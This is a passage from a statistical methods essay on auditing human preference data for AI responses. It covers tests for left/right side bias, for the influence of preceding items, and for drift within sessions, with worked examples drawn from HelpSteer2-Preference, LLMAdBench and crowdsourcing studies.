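If there is no side bias, z will fall beyond 1.96 in either direction only 5% of the time.

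HelpSteer2-Preference fails this test clearly. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues report that raters preferred Response 2 in 41.6% of tasks and Response 1 in 36.5%, while the other 22% averaged out to no preference. Response 2 therefore won 53.3% of the 7,118 pairs that had a winner. The standard error is 0.5 / √7,118, or 0.59 percentage points, so z is about 5.5. Chance would produce an imbalance this large about four times in a hundred million. (This counts each pair once, so repeated judgements of a pair do not inflate n, but clustering by rater still might.)

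The imbalance is real, but its cause is uncertain. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues mention that raters may have favoured the response they read last, or that stronger models may have written Response 2 more often. The raters also scored each response for helpfulness, and Response 2 scored higher in 39.3% of tasks and Response 1 in 33.9%. Excluding ties, Response 2 scored higher in 53.7% of tasks, almost the same as its share of the preferences.

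This is weak support for the stronger-models explanation. Raters scored helpfulness in the same task, with both responses available, just before they chose, so a preference for the last response could have raised its score too. Scores from other people who saw one response at a time would be better evidence.

An auditor who knows which model wrote each response can, for example, repeat the test on pairs written by a single model. A developer can also start randomising the sides and compare the new labels with the old. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026) takes a similar approach, though its workers rated AI responses instead of choosing between them. Some ratings came from a fixed order of responses and some from a random order, and the researchers compared the two to adjust the fixed-order ratings.

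*LLMAdBench* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) randomised the sides and found little bias. Raters compared two versions of the same AI answer that differed only in where an advertisement appeared. Excluding ties, they chose the left version 50.8% of the time when the advertisement had a sponsorship label and 50.9% when it did not. The task is unusual because the two versions share nearly all their text, but random placement means that a difference in quality cannot explain the result.

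These tests need the random placement that raters saw, so they cannot use PRISM's response numbers. In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026) combined three existing sets of human preferences and randomly labelled the responses in each pair A and B, so the share of human choices going to A cannot reveal side bias there either.

### A Bradley-Terry model with a side term

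If stronger models may have appeared more often on one side, the auditor needs to estimate quality and side bias together. Roger Davidson and Robert Beaver extended the Bradley-Terry model in 1977 to do this. Their version multiplies the strength of the first item by a constant, which in terms of scores means adding the side term b introduced earlier:

log-odds(left) = score of left − score of right + b

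When the two responses are equally good, the probability of choosing the left one depends only on b. A b of 0.13 then gives the left response 53.3% of the choices, and a negative b means that raters favour the response on the right.

Most AI responses appear in only one pair, which is too few to estimate a score for each response. The auditor can instead estimate one score for each model that wrote responses. Suppose every pair contains one response from model S and one from model W, and S's response was on the right in 70% of the pairs. Here are two invented situations that the share test cannot distinguish.

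| Situation | S wins when on the right | S wins when on the left | Right-hand response wins overall | Score of S − score of W | b |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| S is better, no side bias | 60% | 60% | 54% | 0.41 | 0 |
| Models are equal, raters favour the right | 54% | 46% | 54% | 0 | −0.16 |

The estimates come from the log-odds that S wins in each position. Half the sum of the two log-odds is the difference in quality, and half their difference is the side term. If S had always been on the right, the auditor would have only one of the two log-odds, and a 60% win rate could mean that S is better, that raters favour the right, or both. Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026) prove the equivalent result for AI judges in *BayesJudge*, showing that quality and position bias can be separated when a judge sees both orders but not when it sees only one.

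The model still depends on how answers were assigned to sides. If S's best answers tended to go on the right, a single score for S would not correct for that.

Ai and colleagues fitted a model of this kind, with one score for each of four advertisement positions. For overall preference, the side term was +0.070 with the sponsorship label and +0.056 without it. These values correspond to a 51.7% and a 51.4% chance of choosing the left version when the two are equally good. Neither estimate was distinguishable from zero. On the same comparisons, the side terms of eight AI judges ranged from −0.92 to +0.41, so the side bias of AI judges is a poor guide to that of human raters.

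A single order effect b may also be too simple. Glickman (2025), in *Paired comparison models with strength-dependent ties and order effects*, notes that the usual extensions for ties and order effects often fit real data poorly, proposes a model in which the order effect can be larger for stronger competitors, and applies it to tournament chess. For AI responses, an auditor might let b vary with length, since a rater who has read two long answers may remember the second one better.

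### The same pair in both orders

The most direct test is to show a rater the same pair again with the sides swapped. If the rater chooses the same response both times, they have followed the content. Choosing the left both times means they have switched responses but kept to the same side.

Any rater who sees a close pair twice, with the sides swapped the second time, will sometimes change their mind, so reversals alone are not evidence of side bias. But without side bias, the rater is equally likely to choose the left response twice or the right response twice. Suppose a rater prefers A to B 70% of the time. They choose left twice if they choose A when A is on the left (70%) and B when B is on the left (30%), which has a probability of 21%. They choose right twice if they choose B and then A, which also has a probability of 21%.

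If the side term is b, the ratio of "left twice" to "right twice" is e^(2b). The two responses' quality scores cancel, so the auditor doesn't need to know which response is better or which model wrote each one.

The standard test for such data is McNemar's test, which in its exact form is a sign test on the reversals. Suppose a rater pool repeats 100 pairs and reverses its choice on 32, with 22 "left twice" and 10 "right twice". The other 68 pairs drop out. If there were no side bias, the 32 reversals would be like 32 coin tosses, and a split at least this uneven has a probability of 0.05. The usual approximation gives nearly the same answer:

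(|22 − 10| − 1)² / (22 + 10) = 3.78, p = 0.052

The estimate of b is half the natural logarithm of 22/10, or 0.39, which means a 60% chance of choosing the left response when the two are equally good. The 95% interval for b runs from about 0.02 to 0.77, which corresponds to a chance of just over 50% to 68%, so 100 repeated pairs are too few to estimate the size of the bias precisely. Detecting a b of 0.13 with 80% power takes about 460 reversals. If raters reverse 30% of their choices, that requires repeating about 1,550 pairs.

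The platform should choose at random which order comes first. Otherwise a change in taste can look like side bias. If the longer response is always on the left the first time, and raters come to prefer longer responses before the second showing, "right twice" will become more common than "left twice". The repeats should also be far enough apart that raters do not recognise them. If a rater remembers a pair and chooses the same response again, the pair no longer counts as a reversal, which reduces statistical power but does not favour either side.

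### Why a consistency rate is not enough

Studies often report only how many choices stayed the same when the responses were swapped. In *PARIKSHA*, Watts, Gumma and colleagues (2024) had people compare AI responses in ten Indian languages, and duplicated 10% of the pairs with the responses swapped. The human verdicts were the same in over 90% of the duplicates on average, and the researchers concluded that position bias was very low.

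That conclusion may be right, but the consistency rate doesn't establish it. Suppose 1,000 repeated pairs produce 100 reversals, a consistency rate of 90%. If 50 of the reversals are "left twice" and 50 are "right twice", there is no sign of side bias. If 90 are "left twice" and 10 are "right twice", b is 1.1, and raters would choose the left response 75% of the time when the two are equally good. Consistency can still be 90% in the second case because most pairs are easy, and raters choose the same response in an easy pair whichever side it is on, even with a strong side bias.

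AI judges show both patterns. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), they chose the first position in both orders for 15.0% of comparisons and the second position in both for 4.2%, a clear bias toward the first. In *LLMAdBench*, GPT-5.4 had a side term of only −0.02 for overall preference with labelled advertisements, yet 13% of its verdicts changed when the responses were swapped.

The test on the PARIKSHA duplicates may also miss the bias of individual raters, because three people judged each comparison and Watts and colleagues used the majority verdict. If one of the three always chose the left, the verdict would not change on any pair where the other two agreed. The test therefore measures the bias of majorities, which is what matters for their leaderboard.

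Another part of the same study provides better evidence. Each AI model supplied Response A and Response B equally often, and the human verdicts showed no particular lean towards either. This is the share test with balanced placement, and it measures direction. The duplicates could add to this evidence. There were about 1,970 of them, so somewhat fewer than 200 verdicts changed, which would be enough for a useful sign test.

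### Close pairs and ties

The same side term has more effect when the two responses are close in quality. With b at 0.2, moving a response from the right to the left raises its chance of winning by 10 percentage points if the two are equally good, by 8 points if it leads by 1, and by 2 points if it leads by 3. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that AI judges also show the most position bias when the difference in quality is small.

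An average over many easy pairs can therefore understate a substantial bias. Suppose the better response leads by 2 in every pair and appears on the left half the time. If b is 0.2, raters choose the left response 52.1% of the time. An auditor who treated the responses as equally good would estimate b at 0.08, less than half its true value.

In HelpSteer2-Preference, the imbalance is largest among the weakest preferences. Raters called Response 2 "slightly better" in 18.5% of tasks and Response 1 in 14.8%, so Response 2 won 55.6% of the slight preferences, compared with 51.6% of the stronger ones. This could happen if undecided raters leaned towards the last response they read, but also if the models behind Response 2 were slightly better and won many pairs by a small margin. Side bias can also change which pairs count as close, because the strength of a preference is part of the rater's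 answer. It is safer to identify close pairs using the judgements of other raters who saw the responses in the opposite order.

Side bias can also depend on whether raters can declare a tie. HelpSteer2-Preference had no tie option, because its developers wanted raters to look harder for differences. A rater who finds no difference must still pick a response, and may simply choose by side. Suppose raters have no side bias when they see a difference, but choose the right-hand response 60% of the time when they don't. If they see no difference in a fifth of the pairs, they will choose the right-hand response 52% of the time overall. The overall share would also be 52% if they saw no difference in a tenth of the pairs and chose the right-hand response in 70% of those. Zhang and colleagues prove that it is impossible to tell from forced choices how many pairs a rater would have called a tie, so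 the data cannot distinguish these two cases.

If the platform does allow ties, the model can include them. Ai and colleagues use a version in which each outcome has a weight, and its probability is its weight divided by the sum of all three:

- left wins: e^(score of left + b)
- right wins: e^(score of right)
- tie: ν × the square root of the other two weights multiplied together

Here ν is a constant that sets how readily raters declare a tie. When the two responses have equal scores, with b = 0.07 and ν = 0.3, the left response wins 45% of the time, the right wins 42%, and 13% are ties. The ratio of left wins to right wins does not depend on ν, so leaving out the ties would not distort the estimate of b if this model is correct.

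The sign test can also include swapped pairs in which the rater declares a tie once and chooses a side the other time. Without side bias, that rater is as likely to choose the left as the right, so the auditor can count each such pair as leaning towards the chosen side. For scales that run from "much better" to "much worse", *Analysis of Ordinal Paired Comparison Data* (Agresti, 1992) describes models that use the strength of each preference and can allow for repeated judgements by the same rater.

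### Raters who lean in opposite directions

A pool of raters can choose left and right equally often even when every rater is biased toward one side. Suppose 100 raters give 200 labels each, and half choose the left response 55% of the time and half choose it 45% of the time. The pooled share for the left is 50%. No individual rater looks unusual either, because each is only 5 points from even and the standard error for 200 labels is 3.5 points.

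The bias appears in the spread between raters. The auditor divides each rater's distance from 50% by its standard error, squares the result, and adds up the squares across raters. If nobody had a side bias, the total for 100 raters would be about 100 and would rarely exceed 125. In this example it would be about 300. A mixed-effects model that gives each rater their own b makes a similar comparison and also works when the scores differ. Both methods need random placement, because otherwise raters may differ only because some saw more of the better responses on the left.

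In *LLMAdBench*, the standard deviation of the left share between annotators was 5.3 points with the sponsorship label and 6.4 points without it. The median annotator made about 49 comparisons and answered six questions about each. Chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 3 points if the six answers were independent and about 7 points if they always agreed. The value expected from chance is somewhere between these, so the observed variation is not clear evidence that the raters had different side biases.

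Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, found much larger differences when 15 experts compared Chinese paintings side by side, each making 3,060 judgements. The share of wins for painting A ranged from 52.8% to 70.0% across experts, far more variation than chance would produce. Every expert was above 50%, so opposite leanings did not cancel out in the average. But the experts worked in three groups with different paintings, and better paintings may have appeared as A more often. Some experts also used the tie option for a quarter of their judgements while others never used it, which could affect the shares. Even if side bias fully explained the results, it might not carry over to written responses.

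### Whether side bias grows with fatigue

The human figures above are averages over all of a rater's work, so they give no indication of whether side bias increases as people tire. If the platform randomised both the sides and the order of the pairs, the auditor can let the terms of the model change during a session:

log-odds(left) = (1 + k × t) × (score of left − score of right) + b₀ + b₁ × t

Here t is the number of hours since the session began, b₀ is the side bias at the start, and b₁ is its growth per hour. A negative k means choices depend less on quality as the session goes on. *Bradley-Terry Models in R* (2025) describes free software that fits order effects and other comparison-specific effects, so it can estimate b₀ and b₁.

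Leaving out k, the influence of quality, can produce a false finding that fatigue increases side bias, because the same bias changes more choices when ratings are noisier. With one response leading by 2 and a side bias b of 0.2, the left share was 52.1%. If fatigue halves the influence of quality and b stays the same, the left share rises to 53.9%.

Swapped pairs separate added noise from growing side bias more cleanly. When quality has less influence on choices, reversals become more common, but the ratio of "left twice" to "right twice" stays at e^(2b), where b is the side bias. The auditor needs some pairs that a rater judges early in a session both times and others that the rater judges late both times, perhaps on different days. Suppose 200 early pairs produce 30 "left twice" and 25 "right twice", and 200 late pairs produce 60 and 30. Reversals rise from 55 to 90, and the estimate of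 b rises from 0.09 to 0.35. The increase in reversals is clear, but the increase in b is not (p = 0.15), so the evidence favours added noise and leaves open whether side bias also grew.

This separation assumes that fatigue weakens the influence of quality on every pair. Some tired raters may instead click on the left for a few pairs without reading them. That would raise both the number of reversals and the ratio, and could reasonably be called an increase in side bias.

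Different raters may also favour different sides when tired, so b₁ could be zero on average while each rater's bias grows. The auditor can use half of a rater's sessions to find which side they favour, then check in the other half whether they choose that side more often late in the session than early. If the auditor used the same sessions for both steps, a chance run of late choices on one side would help make that side the favourite and then count as evidence of growing bias.

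## Tests for the influence of preceding items

A rater's judgement of one pair may affect their judgement of the next. *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2017) describes three ways this can happen.

The gambler's fallacy is the belief that even a short random sequence should look balanced. A worker who has answered "true" several times in a row expects a "false", so their labels alternate too often. In a contrast effect, a good item raises the standard and makes the next one look worse, so neighbouring scores differ too much. In assimilation, the worker starts from the last score and adjusts it too little, so neighbouring scores are too similar.

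Contrast and assimilation, like leniency, cancel in pairwise labels when they affect both responses equally, but a change in the weight a rater gives a feature does not. A rater who has just chosen a response for its warmth may keep looking for warmth, or may be less impressed by it the second time. The gambler's fallacy does not cancel either, because it affects the choice directly: after choosing the left response four times in a row, a rater may feel that the right one is due.

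An auditor tests whether the side a rater chose in the last pair affects the side they choose in the next, and whether the content of the last pair affects what they reward in the next. Random placement separates the two effects because the longer or warmer response is then equally likely to be on either side.

In perception experiments, people judge such things as whether dots are drifting up or down. *Individual difference in serial dependence results from opposite influences of perceptual choices* reports that earlier choices and earlier hand movements push the next judgement in opposite directions, so a single test that combines them could miss both effects. *Adaptive History Biases Result from Confidence-Weighted Accumulation of past Choices* uses separate terms for what people saw, what they chose and which movement they made to answer.

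### The lagged regression

A lagged regression predicts each label partly from the one before. For the side question:

1. Put each rater's labels in order within each session. Keep ties and skipped pairs in the list, so that "last" means the pair the rater actually saw before this one.
2. Leave out the first label of each session, which has no predecessor.
3. Record whether the rater chose left this time and whether they chose left last time.
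4. Calculate the rater's share of left choices among all their *other* labels.
5. Fit the model below, with standard errors that allow for clustering by rater.

log-odds(left) = b + s × (last choice was left) + h × (share of left in other labels) + features of the current pair

If s is −0.2, a rater who chooses left 50% of the time after a right choice will choose left 45% of the time after a left choice. For the content question, the auditor replaces "left" throughout with "the longer response" or any other feature that might carry over.

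If a rater's successive choices of the longer response are correlated, the previous choice may have influenced the current one, or the rater may have been in a mood for long answers both times. The auditor can separate these explanations by predicting the current choice from a property of the previous pair, such as whether its prompt was about a bereavement, rather than from the previous choice. If the platform ordered the pairs at random, the rater's mood had no influence on which pair came first.

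Many datasets lack the records for step 1, and gaps in the records weaken the test. If a developer has deleted a random fifth of the pairs, then about one time in five the previous row in the file is not the pair the rater judged just before, and the estimate of s shrinks by about a fifth.

### The runs test

The runs test needs only one rater's answers in order. A run is an unbroken series of the same answer.

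1. Write out the choices, for example LLRLRRLRLRLLRRLRRLRL.
2. Count the lefts (10), the rights (10) and the runs (15).
3. Calculate the number of runs expected by chance: 1 + 2 × 10 × 10 / 20 = 11.
4. Calculate the standard deviation. With n labels and m = 2 × lefts × rights, it is √[m(m − n) / (n²(n − 1))], which is 2.18 here.
5. Divide the difference by the standard deviation: (15 − 11) / 2.18 = 1.84, so p = 0.07.

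Too many runs suggest that the rater alternates between left and right, and too few suggest that the rater repeats the previous choice. To test a whole pool, the auditor subtracts each rater's expected runs from the observed runs, adds up the differences, and divides the total by the square root of the summed variances. If 200 raters with ten lefts and ten rights each averaged 11.4 runs, z would be 2.6, which is good evidence of alternation even though hardly any rater's result would be significant alone.

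### A correlation that the analysis creates

Raters have different habits, so successive labels in pooled data can be positively correlated even when no item affects the next label. If any two labels from the same rater have a correlation of 0.1, successive ones do too. Subtracting each rater's average from their labels corrects for these differences but biases the estimated correlation downward.

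Subtracting a rater's average from each of their n labels leaves deviations that add up to zero. If one label is above average, the other n − 1 must together be below average by the same amount. The expected correlation between any two deviations is therefore −1/(n − 1), even if every choice was independent. This is −0.005 with 200 labels and −0.053 with 20. LMArena's release identifies sessions but not users, and subtracting the session average would build in a correlation of −0.33 for sessions of four votes. Giving each rater a separate intercept in the regression has the same effect as subtracting their average.

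Miller and Sanjurjo (2018), in *Surprised by the Hot Hand Fallacy?*, show that the problem can arise without any explicit subtraction. Suppose someone flips a fair coin three times and writes down each flip that follows a head. Two of the eight possible sequences, TTT and TTH, leave nothing to write down. In the other six, the share of heads among the recorded flips is 0 for THT, HTT and HTH, ½ for HHT, and 1 for THH and HHH. The average of these shares is 5/12 rather than ½ because each sequence gets equal weight regardless of how many flips are recorded. HHH, for example, has two recorded heads but counts the same as THH, which has one.

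They also prove that the share of successes after a success, minus the share after a failure, has an expected value of exactly −1/(n − 1) across sequences in which both shares exist, whatever the underlying rate. Suppose an auditor calculates this difference for the left-hand choices of 200 raters, each with 20 labels, and averages the results. Even if none of the raters commits the gambler's fallacy, the expected average is −5.3 percentage points, more than three standard errors below zero, so the auditor would wrongly report that they do.

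This error affected a well-known result. In 1985 Gilovich, Vallone and Tversky had 26 college basketball players take about 100 shots each. The players' hit rate was only 3 percentage points higher after three hits than after three misses, and the researchers concluded that a "hot hand" was an illusion. Miller and Sanjurjo calculate that a steady player who hits half of 100 shots should have a hit rate about 8 percentage points lower after three hits than after three misses. After correcting for each player's own record, they estimate the average hot-hand effect at 13 percentage points.

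Shuffling the labels within each rater, as in the permutation test described earlier, avoids the problem because every shuffled sequence has the same number of lefts as the real one and so the same built-in correlation. The runs test also accounts for this correlation. With ten lefts and ten rights, the expected number of runs is 11, whereas 20 independent coin tosses would average 10.5.

Another solution is the leave-one-out share in step 4 of the regression. It measures the rater's habit without using the current label, so it does not force a negative relationship. The auditor must enter it as a predictor, because subtracting it from the label only multiplies the ordinary deviation by n/(n − 1), which leaves the correlation unchanged.

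None of these tests is good at finding a hidden state. Miller and Sanjurjo point out that the runs test and tests based on the last outcome are nearly the same, and that both are weak because one hit is poor evidence of whether a player is "hot". One preference label is similarly poor evidence of a rater's mood, so a null result does not show that moods had no effect.

### Evidence from crowdsourced labels

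Mathur and colleagues applied lagged regressions to existing labels from paid online workers. None of the tasks involved choosing between AI responses, though one, deciding which of two events happened first, is fairly close to a pairwise choice. The table gives their results for the workers they classified as good.

| Task | Items per batch | Control for the right answer | Coefficient of the last label |
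| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 20 | Expert label | −0.169 |
| Which event happened first? | 10 | Expert label | −0.567 |
| How strong is the emotion in a headline? | 10 | Expert score | −0.01 (not significant) |
| How well does a translation keep the meaning? | 100 | Average of at least 15 workers | +0.030 |

The first two coefficients are in log-odds. For a worker with a 50% chance of answering "true" after a "false", they imply a 46% chance after a "true" in the sentence task and a 36% chance in the event task. Contrast or the gambler's fallacy could explain this alternation. With all workers included, neither coefficient was significant and the one for events was positive (+0.198), perhaps because some people gave the same answer to every item. The regressions for these two tasks also included each worker's share of "true" answers, excluding the current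 answer, so the short batches should not have caused the negative coefficients.

Translation scores showed assimilation, which faded over each batch of 100 sentences. The coefficient for good workers fell from 0.044 in the first third to 0.015 in the last. Workers whose scores failed the quality checks had a much larger coefficient, 0.192.

Averaging scores across workers did not remove the effect. With one worker per translation, translations that followed a high-quality one scored 0.18 standard deviations higher than those that followed a low-quality one. With 15 workers, the gap was still 0.12. All the workers on a batch saw its translations in the same order, so each translation had the same predecessor for everyone and its scores were biased in the same direction. Mathur and colleagues recommend giving each worker a different random order so that these errors tend to average out.

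The shared order also affects the regression for translations. That regression used an average score in place of the right answer, and the average came from people who saw the items in the same order, so it already contained some of the order effect. The coefficient of 0.030 therefore probably understates the influence of the previous item.

A raised or lowered standard applies to both items in a direct comparison, so its effect mostly cancels. The alternation in the two binary tasks is therefore more relevant to preference labels than the larger body of evidence on scores.

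### Random order in place of known answers

In the binary tasks, expert labels controlled for the order of the items, since correct labels will alternate if true statements happen to follow false ones. They also showed that the remaining dependence consisted of mistakes.

Preference data usually has no such labels. A separate random order for each rater can replace their first use, because it makes the content of each pair unrelated to the content of the one before, but it cannot replace their second. If raters choose left 45% of the time after a left choice and 50% after a right choice, the auditor may be able to show that sequence matters, but cannot identify the altered labels or tell which percentage is closer to the raters' usual preference.

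Chen, Moskowitz and Shue (2016), in *Decision-Making under the Gambler's Fallacy*, studied professionals in three settings that differ in just this respect.

| Setting | Order of cases | Right answer known? | Main result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US asylum judges | Random assignment to judges, first come first served | No | Approval 0.5 points less likely after an approval, and up to 3.3 points in some subgroups |
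| Loan officers in an experiment in India | Randomised | Yes | Up to 9% of decisions reversed among moderate officers on flat pay |
| Baseball umpires | Not random | Yes, from the measured path of the ball | A strike call 1.5 points less likely after a strike call |

The umpires' bias more than doubled for pitches near the edge of the strike zone, where the right call was least obvious. Pairs of responses of similar quality may be the most vulnerable for the same reason. Loan officers showed less bias when their pay depended more on accuracy and when they spent longer on an application.

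Chen and colleagues could estimate the share of the judges' decisions that the sequence had changed, though they could not identify any individual decision as wrong. The share is 2 × d × a × (1 − a), where d is the drop in approvals after an approval and a is the overall approval rate. By the same formula, a 5-point drop in left-hand choices after a left-hand choice would change 2.5% of preference labels if raters choose left half the time overall.

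The average effect among the judges was small, and the study needed 150,357 decisions to measure it. Detecting an effect of half a percentage point on which side raters choose, with 80% power, would take about 314,000 independent preference labels, more than the 233,319 comparisons in Community Alignment.

Balancing the random left-right order can also create a correlation between successive choices. Suppose a platform puts the stronger of two models on the left in exactly five of every ten pairs. A rater who chooses that model 73% of the time and ignores earlier pairs will produce a correlation of about −0.02 between the sides chosen in successive pairs. *Can Serial Dependencies in Choices and Neural Activity Explain Choice Probabilities?* describes a check for this problem in animal experiments. The researchers kept the real order of the trials, simulated choices that depended only on the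 current trial, and ran the same analysis on them. An auditor can do this with simulated raters and use the resulting correlation as the baseline.

### Telling the mechanisms apart

Chen and colleagues also looked two decisions back, because explanations that predict the same effect of the last decision can predict different effects of the one before it. The table ranks the chance of a "yes" under each explanation.

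| Last two decisions, older first | Gambler's fallacy | Contrast with the last case only | Quota of approvals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No, no | Highest | Higher | Highest |
| Yes, no | Second | Higher | Middle |
| No, yes | Third | Lower | Middle |
| Yes, yes | Lowest | Lower | Lowest |

In preference data, a rater who tries to choose each side equally often would be following something like a quota. Chen and colleagues found that, for the same number of recent approvals, a later one mattered more than an earlier one, which counts against quotas. Contrast effects are harder to rule out because they would produce the same ranking as the gambler's fallacy if people also remembered the case before last.

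Chen and colleagues also used the quality of the previous case to distinguish contrast effects from the gambler's fallacy. A contrast effect should depend on how good that case was, while the gambler's fallacy, in its simplest form, depends only on the previous decision. Among judges and loan officers, the quality of the previous case made no difference to the next decision once the analysis included the previous decision. This favours the gambler's fallacy, but the researchers may have measured quality too imprecisely to detect a contrast effect.

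### Recent work on labelling and preference data

Published estimates of how preceding items influence successive choices between AI responses are hard to find. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) lists order effects and shifting reference points among the possible distortions in human ratings of AI responses, and suggests randomising the order to estimate order effects.

In *Intelligent Calibration for Bias Reduction in Sentiment Corpora Annotation Process*, Toker, Sarne and Schler found anchoring in another labelling task, where people rated the sentiment of one review after another. Starting with a carefully chosen set of reviews reduced the effect. This fits the finding that assimilation in translation scores was strongest early on.

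In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset*, Gailit, Muischnek and Sirts (2025) had people rate 1,000 texts on a scale from fully objective to fully subjective. One annotator said in an interview that after several subjective texts they may have started looking for signs of objectivity, and so rated the next texts as more objective. This is only one person's impression, but a change in what an annotator looks for would not necessarily cancel out in a pairwise choice. Each annotator saw the texts in a different random order, so a lagged regression on the existing ratings could test for this effect.

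## Tests for drift within sessions and over time

A rater can also change slowly, over an afternoon or over the months of a project, regardless of the previous item. An auditor tests for such drift by relating the labels to position in the session, time since the last break, hour of the day and calendar date. The model is easy to fit but hard to interpret, because the pairs, the raters still at work and the platform may also change with these variables. This problem has affected several well-known findings of drift, most of which come from tasks other than comparing AI responses.

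### What can drift

A change in leniency affects both responses in a pair equally, so it doesn't show up in comparisons, and the auditor needs outcomes that do. The table lists four, with an invented example in which raters' tastes and side bias stay the same but their consistency factor c halves. The better response leads by 2 in every pair before the change, and it is the longer one in 60% of pairs.

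| Outcome | What the data must contain | Effect of halving c |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Choices of the left response | Random sides and a record of them | 52.1% to 53.9%, if b is 0.2 |
| Ties | A tie option | 9% to 12%, if ν is 0.3 |
| Agreement between two raters on a pair | Several labels per pair, with times | 79% to 61% |
| Choices of the longer response | Both texts | 58% to 55% |

When ratings become noisier, the rate of left-side choices, the rate of ties, the preference for longer responses and agreement between raters all change, even if raters' tastes have not. Noise pulls the preference for longer responses towards 50%, so a drift away from 50% is better evidence of a change in taste than a drift towards it. Agreement reacts most strongly to noise, but it also falls if raters stay consistent while their tastes move apart.

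### A regression with four clocks

For choices of the longer response, the regression might be

log-odds(longer) = rater term + f(position) + g(time since break) + p × sin(2πh/24) + q × cos(2πh/24) + k(date) + features of the pair

The functions f, g and k are smooth curves that software builds from short pieces joined end to end, with a penalty for bending. If a straight line fits well, the penalty straightens the curve. If raters' performance holds steady for an hour and then declines, the curve can follow that pattern.

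The sine and cosine terms describe a daily cycle in the hour h, so the curve starts and ends the day at the same value. If p is 0.07 and q is −0.07, the preference for longer responses is highest at 9 a.m. and lowest at 9 p.m. The height of the wave is √(0.07² + 0.07²), or about 0.1, so a rater who chooses the longer response 50% of the time on average would range from 47.5% to 52.5% over the day. If everyone works from nine to five, the data cover only a third of the cycle, and an ordinary smooth curve in h is safer.

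Logs often give times in a single time zone, so the auditor has to convert them to each rater's local time. A gap in the log also may not be a rest. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that workers may rotate between preference tasks and safety labelling for the same vendor, in which case an apparent break could be an hour spent labelling disturbing content.

An auditor can usually trust estimates of drift within sessions (f) more than estimates of drift over calendar time (k). A platform can randomise the order of pairs within a session, and the auditor can then test f by shuffling positions within each session. Platforms rarely randomise which pairs raters see in March and which in June, so estimates of k usually depend on the controls for the features of the pair.

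### Clocks that cannot be separated

Suppose every session starts at nine. Let the log-odds change by α for each hour of work, because of fatigue, and by β for each hour of the day, whatever the rater has been doing. After t hours of work the time is 9 + t, so

log-odds = a + α × t + β × (9 + t) = (a + 9β) + (α + β) × t

The data determine only the sum α + β. If the sum is −0.1, fatigue could explain all of it, time of day could explain all of it, or fatigue could contribute −0.3 while raters' waking up contributes +0.2. More labels would make the estimate of the sum more precise but would not separate α from β. Software that penalizes curvature may still print one curve for each clock, but the penalty then determines how the slope is divided between them. If the lunch break always falls at noon, a third clock, time since the break, is tied to these two.

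*Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study in which 197 radiologists read mammograms. Their specificity, the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared, fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. We can't tell from these two figures whether the drop came from the time of day or from the scans already read.

Staggered starts can separate the effect of hours worked (α per hour) from that of time of day (β per hour) only if the same rater starts at different hours on different days, preferably by random draw. Suppose instead that half the raters always start at nine and half always start at one. At two o'clock, one group has worked for five hours and the other for one, but the groups consist of different people, so the rater term removes this comparison. The term absorbs 9β for the first group and 13β for the second, and only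 the sum α + β can be estimated.

The same problem arises with dates over longer periods. Each rater's days since joining increase in step with the date, so a model with a rater term cannot separate a straight-line trend in one from a straight-line trend in the other, even if raters joined at different times. Measuring experience in labels instead of days helps if raters work at uneven rates.

### Change points

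A new guideline or a redesigned screen can change the labels overnight. If the auditor knows the date in advance, one comparison of before and after is enough. If not, the auditor can search for the date:

1. List the possible dates, leaving out the first and last 15% of the period, where one side would have too few labels.
2. For each date, subtract the share of longer choices before it from the share after it, and divide by the standard error.
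3. Keep the largest result, ignoring its sign.
4. Shuffle whole weeks of data and repeat steps 2 and 3, 9,999 times. The p-value follows as in any permutation test.

Searching for the week when preferences changed amounts to running many tests, so the largest z statistic has to exceed about 3, instead of the usual 1.96, to be significant at the 5% level. Suppose raters give 500 labels a week for 20 weeks, and choose the longer response 52% of the time in the first 12 weeks and 56% afterwards. If the labels are independent, z is about 3.9. With a design effect of 2, z is about 2.8, which is significant if the auditor already knew that the guidelines changed in week 12, but not if the auditor found week 12 by searching.

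A significant difference between labels before and after a date does not establish that the change was sudden, since a steady trend would also produce one. The auditor should check whether the rate is flat on either side of the date. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, one annotator's rate of "annoying" labels was flat within each of two batches but jumped between them. A straight line fitted to all of that annotator's labels would have looked like gradual fatigue. Analysing the first batch before labelling the second could also have primed the annotators. Because the items came in random order, the jump would affect all groups of papers alike, so comparisons between groups are safer than the absolute rates.

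A gradual decline in the pooled labels can also come from raters who each change abruptly. If each of 100 raters is careful up to some point and careless after it, and these points are spread evenly over the session, the average quality of their labels will decline in a straight line. Pool-wide averages can also hide individual declines. Mou and colleagues found nine annotators of small pictures of animals and vehicles who passed the attention checks but whose accuracy fell by more than 10 points between the first and second halves of their sessions. However, a search through a large pool will turn up some drops of this size by chance, and the researchers could measure accuracy only because the pictures have known answers.

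### A decline over fifty tweets

*Order Effects in Annotation Tasks* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2024) reports apparently clean evidence of drift within a session. In the study, 908 annotators each judged up to 50 tweets for hate speech and for offensive language, producing 44,550 labels of each kind. The fiftieth tweet was about 2.8 percentage points less likely than the first to be labeled hateful, and 4.5 points less likely to be labeled offensive. The researchers tentatively suggest fatigue or boredom as the cause. Annotators judged one tweet at a time, so part of the effect could be a change in leniency.

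Fifteen people judged each batch of tweets, and all of them saw the tweets in the same random order. If chance put several hateful tweets near the start of a batch, all 15 people recorded a high rate of hateful tweets there, so a test that treats their judgments as independent counts the same chance ordering 15 times.

The published standard errors do not allow for this. About 30% of the labels were "hateful", the positions from 1 to 50 have a standard deviation of 14.4, and the usual formula for independent labels gives

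√(0.30 × 0.70) / (14.4 × √44,550) = 0.00015

This is the standard error that Beck and colleagues report for hate speech, and the same formula reproduces their 0.00016 for offensive language. The following recalculation, which is not in their paper, assumes that the 15 labels on a tweet have a correlation of 0.4. The design effect is then 1 + 14 × 0.4 = 6.6, so the standard errors should be √6.6, or about 2.6, times as large.

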